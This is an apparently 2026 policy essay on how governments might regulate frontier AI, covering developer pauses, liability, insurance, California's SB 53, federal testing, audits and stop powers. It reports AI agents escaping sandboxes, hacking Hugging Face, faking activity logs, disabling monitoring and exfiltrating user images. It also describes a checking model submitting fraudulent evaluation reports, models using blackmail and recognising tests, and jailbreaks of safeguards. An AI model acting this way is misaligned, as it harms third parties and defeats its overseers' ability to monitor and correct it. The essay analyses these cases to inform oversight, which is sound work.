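The new controls did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents attack its defenses, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed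 within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

On October 6, a model that OpenAI used to check test results tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. On October 22, METR and Redwood disclosed weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

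In Anthropic's latest delay, chief executive Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that the company would postpone pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a large dataset. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first and that no incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic will lose somewhat less than six weeks of progress.

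The companies have also asked for limits on the whole industry. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other on September 12. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a government power to block training or releases. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. OpenAI's leaders replied by proposing a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, to be raised as safeguards improve, but did not say who would enforce it.

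David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Sacks, quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while companies with many small custom models cannot. Amodei would apply the rules only to developers at or near the frontier, which would largely answer this objection, but he left the exact boundary to a regulator. The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the charge of capture. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas the public is watching AI closely and distrusts the industry.

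The developers may still gain from a slowdown. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks it would make it easier for investors to see how the companies will become profitable, because each new model costs more than the last. That is a reason to examine the developers' proposals carefully, though a rule that helps a company can also reduce risk.

Competition law gives even companies that are willing to slow down a reason to want legislation. A court might treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Each developer can pause alone, but it may need the government's help to get its rivals to pause too.

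### Liability and insurance

Developers without a federal safety rule can still face lawsuits. Under negligence law, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays for certain harms even if it was careful. A company that expects to pay under either standard has a reason to prevent accidents. It can also choose the cheapest precaution that works, whereas under a detailed rule made in advance, a less informed regulator makes that choice.

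Liability, like a fine, deters less when the harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can pay only a tenth of the damage, so its own expected loss is $100 million. A precaution that costs $150 million and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm. But it would save the developer only $50 million, so the developer would reject it.

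Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. A high valuation only partly solves this problem. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in November, but much of that value depends on future sales and could disappear after a catastrophe, just when the company needed it to pay claims.

Liability also depends on tracing the harm to a developer. If victims in the example could identify the responsible developer in only one case out of five, the precaution would save the developer just $10 million. The 2026 incidents suggest that tracing is hard in practice. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI told it. OpenAI's agents also uploaded 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside websites, and the company could not match the images to accounts because it had anonymized the data. It therefore could not notify the people affected, who would find it hard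 to sue without knowing about the uploads.

Near misses are another difficulty, because courts generally award damages for harm that has already occurred. A developer may owe little after a serious safety failure that, by luck, does little damage. A rule made in advance can require the developer to fix the problem before it recurs and does more damage.

Insurance could correct some of these weaknesses. If the developer in the example had to buy $300 billion of cover on top of its own assets, a fair premium would be $300 million a year, leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit. If the insurer halved the premium when the developer halved the risk, the developer would save $150 million on the premium and reduce its own expected loss by $50 million, so the $150 million precaution would be worth buying.

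Insurance premiums can encourage safety only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones. If every developer pays the same premium, each has less reason to prevent accidents that its policy covers in full, a problem economists call moral hazard.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm even though being insured can make companies less careful. Insurers can inspect a company, adjust its premium, make it pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover it. Some have funded safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. But insurers have also underpriced coverage to win customers, and some have encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers, because market forces give companies little reason to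 prevent them.

Ordinary insurance policies typically exclude catastrophes, so Trout would like a specialized insurer to cover a few major developers against them, ideally one that those developers own together. He does not expect such an insurer to appear unless the government requires developers to carry carefully designed cover. A developer could not meet that requirement through an insurance company that it alone owns, since the risk would then stay with the developer. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, which has an interest in the subject but did not fund the research.

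This kind of insurance would need its own binding rule, though regulators would have fewer technical details to decide. They would still have to set the amount of cover, and insurers would have to price accidents that have never happened. Insurance would not solve the tracing problem either, because a liability insurer pays only when someone can show that its client is responsible.

### Is voluntary restraint enough?

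An opponent of regulation can point out that developers changed their behavior faster than Congress could have forced them to. OpenAI redesigned its controls within weeks of discovering the breach, while Amodei's September essay had led to no new law eleven weeks later. OpenAI's engineers also knew which work was dangerous and could restart the rest. A legal pause might have stopped all of this work, including research on better safeguards.

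Supporters of regulation can reply that OpenAI acted only after its agents had broken into another company, although its staff had seen warning signs in May and June. OpenAI ended each pause when it decided it was ready, although the outside evaluators had not checked all its repairs. Anthropic's withdrawn pledge shows that a developer can abandon even a formal promise to stop.

Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that companies sometimes act before an accident happens. However, it required fairly little sacrifice. The company's shares rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement, though a broker had also just recommended the stock. Nobody has yet seen how a leading developer would behave if a longer pause threatened its position. Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

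Voluntary restraint seems to lower the baseline risk but often comes too late. A federal rule that only required developers to pause after a serious breach might add little at companies that already do so. A requirement to monitor agents during internal tests could have added more. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the guardrails it used in its public products, but had not applied to the test, would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. It is less certain that a regulator would have known to require such monitoring, because before the breach even OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on other work that it considered more dangerous.

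## Rules on disclosure and incident reporting

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, but outsiders did not know about them. Disclosure rules are meant to keep outsiders better informed. A developer can still choose its own precautions, but it must publish them and report serious incidents to the government.

Disclosure rules could lower risk by making developers think about their precautions in advance. A developer that must publish a safety framework has to state how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Journalists, investors and employees can then compare the framework with what the company does, and a court can punish the company for lying. Incident reports can warn other developers about a failure before they repeat it, and can give lawmakers evidence for later rules that require particular precautions.

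None of these steps directly stops a dangerous model, so their benefit depends on what people do with the information. Shen, Liu and colleagues argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that when laws require developers to describe their training data, the required information often doesn't serve the law's stated goal, officials have trouble checking it, and publishing it may not change anyone's behavior. Safety frameworks contain different information, but disclosing them can fail in the same ways.

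### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 is the main American test of this approach. It applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must:

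- publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year;
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a report when they release a new frontier model, summarizing their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

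The framework must cover things such as risk thresholds, the security of model weights and the chance that a model will get around oversight inside the company. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model evading control. The definition covers AI-specific risk fairly broadly but AI-aggravated risk only in part. It includes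 a terrorist using a model to build a biological weapon, but apparently not a criminal closely directing a model's attack on a hospital network.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be short, with the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description of it and a note on whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will learn about them mainly through anonymized annual summaries, which begin in January 2027.

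SB 53 also prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks or violations of the law. These employees can sue over retaliation, but only the Attorney General can enforce the publication and reporting duties. National Law Review notes that the protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming while working on an unrelated product may not qualify.

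New York and Illinois have similar laws with the same definition of a critical safety incident. However, the bill New York's legislature first passed also barred releases that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, and Illinois restricts the sharing of reports on internal use.

A federal law could be added without making companies report twice. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. No such federal rule exists yet.

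### How frameworks change

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework but does not specify how strict the framework must be. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, points out that a company could lawfully say in its framework that it does almost nothing about these risks. A company can also replace a promise it finds inconvenient by publishing a new version of the framework. The group's criticism goes slightly too far, because the company must justify its changes and critics can challenge that justification, though only if they can tell what has changed.

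In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often someone who read only a developer's own account of a revision to its safety framework, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of the material changes. Zhu collected the public frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, the strength of a promise, the threshold that triggered it or the consequence of crossing that threshold.

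Eight of the pairs came with such an account, and these pairs contained 392 material changes. Under a strict standard, which required an account to show both what kind of commitment had changed and in which direction, the accounts did not identify 252 of the changes (64 percent). Under a lenient standard, which accepted a mention of the general type of commitment, they did not identify 118 (30 percent). xAI published no account for the other four pairs.

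Google DeepMind's framework contains a typical example. One version set a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, for example by doubling its 2020–2024 pace. The company's announcement of the next version said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but the new threshold referred only to "historical rates", which makes it harder for an outsider to judge whether a model has crossed it.

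Of the changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it out of the binding framework. The share falls to about 48 percent if the 173 commitments that developers added are included. Neither percentage measures whether developers became less safe, since one important new commitment could outweigh several minor deletions. Developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Under the strict standard, their accounts failed to identify 70 percent of the weakened commitments and 52 percent of the strengthened ones.

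The study has serious limits. Zhu, its only author, designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Versions of the language model Claude did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no other person coded the documents independently. Claude is made by Anthropic, whose framework supplied two of the eight pairs. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments, their agreement with Zhu on whether developers had announced a change fully, partly or not at all fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. They agreed much more often, in 94 percent of cases, on the simpler question of whether the account pointed to the change at all. The 30 percent figure is therefore more reliable than the 64 percent figure.

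The sample is also small, with eight pairs from six developers. It excludes five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Including them would lower the average. However, Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, in which it dropped its pledge to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its commitments but did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes under the strict standard.

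Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little work, since a computer can compare two documents in seconds and the developer would only have to label the material edits. SB 53 currently requires a justification, but a company can sincerely explain the purpose of a revision without mentioning most of what it changed.

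### Why the July intrusions fell outside the law

Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The table compares them with the break-in at Hugging Face.

| What SB 53 covers | How it applies to the July intrusions |
|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Damage far below the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion |
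| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but no known death or injury followed |
| Deception by a model that undermines the developer's controls and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce that deception | Disputed |

The intrusions could therefore have qualified only as deception. Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to complete their task. Later evidence makes deception more plausible. The outside investigators found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

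The exception for tests probably does not settle the matter either. The statute excludes only deception that a test was designed to bring out, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill. OpenAI had not asked the agents to deceive the company or attack an outside business. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, however, describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

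The remaining requirement is that the deception show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest to satisfy, because the breach caused limited financial harm and no physical injury. A regulator could reasonably disagree, because hundreds of agents had broken into a company without human direction, and an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the dangers SB 53 names. If the same agents had reached a power company, the damage might have been much greater.

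California interpreted its law more narrowly. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law was never intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Mission Local also reported that the law did not cover the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website.

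The definition has a practical flaw whichever reading is right. A developer may need a long investigation to establish whether a model deceived it and how much more dangerous the model is than people thought, yet an incident report is supposed to start that investigation. The developer also makes the first judgment, so it can decide in good faith that it has nothing to report, and the state may never learn that the question came up.

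### Proposed repairs

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report events such as loss of control or theft of a model, even when nobody is hurt. They would also require reports of unexpected behavior that reveals advanced skill in biology or hacking, or a failure of security. They would let a developer send a brief notice while it contains the problem and a fuller report later. An agency would have the power to ask follow-up questions, such as what the staff knew and when. For less urgent events, regular reports that combine several cases could reduce paperwork.

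OpenAI has also asked for changes to SB 53. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require monitoring of frontier models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It would also strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The company had opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

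The monitoring requirement addresses incidents that developers would otherwise fail to notice and so could not report, even under a wider definition. OpenAI, for example, did not notice several of its June incidents until August or later. Suppose, hypothetically, that developers notice 60 percent of dangerous incidents, 10 percent of those meet the legal definition, and companies report 90 percent of the ones that do. The state then receives reports of 5.4 percent of all dangerous incidents. If companies reported every incident that met the definition, the figure would rise to only 6 percent. With the reporting rate still at 90 percent, a definition that covered half the incidents developers notice would raise it to 27 percent. If monitoring also helped developers notice 90 percent of incidents, it would reach about 40 percent.

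Newsom ordered state agencies in September to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The resulting report, released on November 18, recommends reporting more kinds of incident and shortening the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that it would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Beyond disclosure, it recommends compulsory outside testing and emergency shutdowns.

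The shorter deadline would probably matter less than the wider definition. OpenAI announced the breach within about two days of detecting it, so a 48-hour deadline would have made little difference. The 48 hours also start only when the developer discovers the incident, which may be weeks after the agents have done the damage.

Wider reporting could send a small agency hundreds of trivial reports, causing it to miss the important one, and detailed reports could expose security flaws if they leaked. A company that has to report whatever its risk assessments reveal, but can decide how thorough they are, also has a reason to look less carefully. Arnold and Llerena would counter this by setting minimum requirements for the assessments. OpenAI's monitoring proposal could also help, because it would make it harder for a company to avoid finding problems by not looking for them.

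These are still proposals. Newsom leaves office in January, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on legislation. Newsom has also urged Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum.

### Disclosure as a source of evidence

The best defense of SB 53 is that it was meant as a first step toward a final safety rule. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure lets lawmakers act early without choosing the precautions themselves. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, while public bodies check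 the claims and learn what a stricter law should require.

The report acknowledges that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it hears about serious incidents. Its writers knew the subject well, but some also have ties to the organizations involved. Since finishing the report, one has joined Anthropic and another the California office that receives incident reports.

This is a persuasive argument for starting with disclosure. A federal agency ordered in 2025 to write detailed testing rules might well have focused on public releases, as many proposals did, and missed the danger from agents during internal tests. The published frameworks have also proved useful, since Zhu could not have compared the versions if companies had kept them private.

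SB 53 has worked less well at producing evidence about accidents. The most important evidence of 2026 came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's announcements, and investigators whom OpenAI chose to admit under limits it helped set. The state's first summary of incident reports isn't due until January. If companies apply the definition as narrowly as the Office of Emergency Services did, that summary may contain very little.

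The law's supporters could answer that its failure showed what needed fixing. Within four months of OpenAI's announcement, California had held a hearing, identified the gap in the definition and drafted a fix. That argument is reasonable for a state whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, but weaker for a federal law. Congress can take years to amend a statute even when most members agree, as Americans for Responsible Innovation warns, so copying SB 53 into federal law could preserve its mistakes. If the federal law also displaced state rules, California could no longer correct those mistakes for its own residents. Congress could reduce this danger by letting an agency update the list of reportable incidents.

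### Enforcement and changes in conduct

No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 is publicly known. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this, saying that part of its own framework was ambiguous and that it had clarified the wording in the model's safety report (Nolan, 2026). The dispute points to a problem with enforcing promises that companies write themselves, because vague wording makes a violation harder to prove.

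Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear" whether any company was complying with the law. The state receives some information that the public does not, but a summary of a developer's risk assessment still depends on the developer's honesty.

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions an SB 53 claim. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he calls dangerous, which could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine. The company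 replied that he had singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

The lawsuit relies partly on OpenAI's own statements. Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive and cites its October report that agents had been able to disable monitoring. Public statements can therefore make a developer accountable under older laws, as supporters of disclosure hope, but they can also make the most candid company the easiest to sue. If reporting is voluntary, a cautious lawyer may advise saying less, which is a good reason to require every developer to report the same kinds of incident.

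Some evidence suggests that SB 53 has changed what companies write. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework, in which it promises to justify material changes within 30 days, in wording that closely follows the law. It also promises a list of changes, which the law does not require, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders cannot check the list against them.

Zhu's figures do not show that developers became more open about their revisions after the law took effect. Under the strict standard, the accounts failed to identify 60 percent of material changes in three pairs completed before January 2026 and 67 percent in five pairs completed afterward. Only two developers appear in both groups. Anthropic's rate rose from 56 to 67 percent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent. With so few revisions, the overall increase could easily be due to which companies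 happened to update their frameworks.

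## Testing, audits and the power to stop a model

If a developer only has to disclose its safety practices, it still judges its own models. Outside testing gives part of that job to people who have less reason to approve a release. The legal authority to halt a model's training, release or operation lets a government act on what the testers find. The United States has some voluntary testing, but Congress has passed no statute designed to stop a dangerous model.

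### The review under Order 14409

The federal review starts with a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's ability to attack and defend computer systems. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the next steps in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides whether the model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect trade secrets. After that, the model can go to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the developer and the government choose together.

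Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the framework gives the government no authority to approve or block a model's general release. The order sets no penalty for refusing to take part, although Levi and colleagues warn that refusing might put a developer at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts.

The administration reportedly considered making reviews mandatory. Trump postponed the signing in May because he feared the order would get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*. An earlier draft set the review at 90 days. David Sacks welcomed the cut to 30 days because developers could fit the review into their other preparations without delaying a release. He also said the framework should cover only a "meaningful step-change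 in cyber capabilities", as Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports.

That limit could let large changes through in small steps. Five successive versions, each 15 percent better than the last, would double a model's ability, but perhaps none would look like a step-change. A model with an alarming new skill in biology but ordinary hacking ability wouldn't qualify.

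Outsiders cannot check where the agencies set the threshold. The White House met its August 1 deadline for the framework but would not disclose the contents or the start date (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the framework on October 13 (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The benchmark itself should stay secret, since foreign hackers could use it to work out which attacks the government can detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts this but objects that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. Some of the developer's own staff may never learn how their model scored, because they lack security clearance.

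The government has delayed releases anyway. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the review is now voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

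A formal permit system would need a new law or an existing statutory power, and Just Security expects courts to quickly block one that has neither. A request is harder to challenge because the company has agreed to it. The Center for American Progress does not identify a test result behind either restriction. The two cases show that the government can hold back a model, but they are weak evidence that its tests can identify which models should be held back.

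### CAISI's tests, staff and budget

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leads the government's unclassified testing. Since Trump renamed AI, its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes a remit that emphasizes "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. That remit is wider than the cyber review under Order 14409, but the examples are all AI-aggravated risks. The page does not mention a model escaping its developer's control.

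By the spring of 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to ExecutiveGov. That helps testers find out what a model can do once someone has bypassed its safeguards. CAISI has also tested models it can examine without permission, such as the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

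The clearest known benefit of testing is better safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, access to unpublished versions of the programs that screen a model's inputs and answers. Government testers found several ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies used the findings to strengthen their defenses. Testing can therefore reduce risk even when the testers have no power to block a release, as long as the developer wants to fix what they find.

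CAISI does this work on a small budget. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the think tank IFP counts about $15 million once it includes half of a two-year federal loan. Anthropic takes in $15 million in less than two hours at its October run rate. NIST describes CAISI's teams as small and gives no headcount on its recruitment page. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 employees, with nothing left for computing.

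IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million. A bill from Jay Obernolte would authorize $20 million a year, which Congress would still have to appropriate. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, as Roll Call (2026) reported from the House Science Committee.

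Politics, as well as money, may constrain CAISI. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He argued that publishing them helps other researchers and warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI later published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released in mid-June, so any such instruction was not absolute. In October, the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move might give testers more influence over decisions, but it would also bring them closer to the politicians who want a particular result.

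### What a test can establish

A model that breaks into a test network can break into networks of that kind, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. IFP notes that a model's performance increasingly depends on the software and tools around it, so evaluators have to experiment with different setups. A team with a week and a small computing budget will miss abilities that a criminal might find in six months.

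Rare behavior is also easy to miss. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000. A tester who runs 1,000 tasks has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it, and would need to run about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, it will act dangerously in about 100 of them.

More tests would solve that problem, but they would not help much with a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a bad objective during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so evaluators cannot tell the two apart however many such records they collect.

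Some evidence suggests that models can recognize tests. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers, given goals that conflicted with their instructions, resorted to blackmail or leaked information. The models also distinguished test settings from real use. This makes a good test result weaker evidence of safety, but it does not mean that current models routinely hide dangerous plans.

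Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden objective before it is tested, and that a model without one always passes. If a model with a hidden objective would pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If such a model recognizes most tests and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9 percent, so the regulator learns almost nothing from it.

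Researchers can also look inside the model with a linear probe, a simple program trained to recognize patterns in the model's internal activity, such as those that accompany a lie. Seth and Sankarapu cite one study in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Even with probes this accurate, a regulator would still have to decide what to do with an alarm. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, only about one alarm in eleven would be real, because the probe would wrongly flag about ten honest responses for each deceptive one it caught.

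Seth and Sankarapu think such methods are too immature to replace ordinary testing, and note that independent evaluators usually lack the access to a model's internals that probes require. They think behavioral tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as whether a system treats two groups of people differently. It is therefore reasonable for a law to require developers to test for particular dangerous abilities, but no developer could yet comply with a law that required proof that a model has no hidden objective.

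### What auditors need

Auditors usually ask for more access to a model, and companies resist because access can expose trade secrets or help someone copy the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much that access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied three resources: how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was, as a proxy for computing power.

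| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More questions and more computing power |
| Detect a developer passing off the answer to one question as the answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internal layers |
| Detect lies by a language model | Four open-weight models | Some access to internal layers, with little gain from more |

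Auditors can sometimes make up for one kind of access with another. If a company refuses to reveal a model's internals, it could let a fairness auditor ask the model more questions instead. This would help much less if the auditor suspected the company of faking the answers, since more questions would mostly produce more answers the auditor couldn't trust. A federal law that promised auditors "adequate access" without specifying what they were looking for could therefore give them the wrong kind of access.

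The experiments differ substantially from an audit of a frontier model. Most of the audited models were tiny, and even the language models were far smaller than the leading commercial systems. None of the tasks involved agents working on a company's network, where an auditor would also want activity logs and interviews with staff. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to documents and logs.

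The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how a company can limit an audit it has agreed to. The three researchers could investigate only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their report. Better access can make a large difference, even on a short visit. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses.

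An audit requirement also works only if employers comply with it. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use it must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit summaries from 18, or less than 5 percent, and notices to applicants from 13.

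The 95 percent of those employers that published no audit did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only where software substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does. An employer with no published audit may be violating the law, may use no such software, or may have concluded that a manager still makes the real decision. An outsider cannot tell which, so nobody can calculate the compliance rate.

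Congress could avoid part of this problem because there are so few frontier developers. A regulator could list the companies above a compute or revenue threshold and ask each for its audit. The New York difficulty would return if a developer could decide whether a model is "covered" or an experiment counts as a "deployment". A company that pays its own auditor also has some influence over the result, though a rule could let the regulator assign auditors.

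### Proposed stop powers and the European law

Congress is considering several ways to let officials stop a model. Details of these proposals come from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and, for the superintelligence ban, The Standard. The European Union already has a comparable power under its AI Act.

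| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident, which the company must report within 15 days | Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable danger in the near future, with damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Contempt of court for disobeying the judge, under general law |
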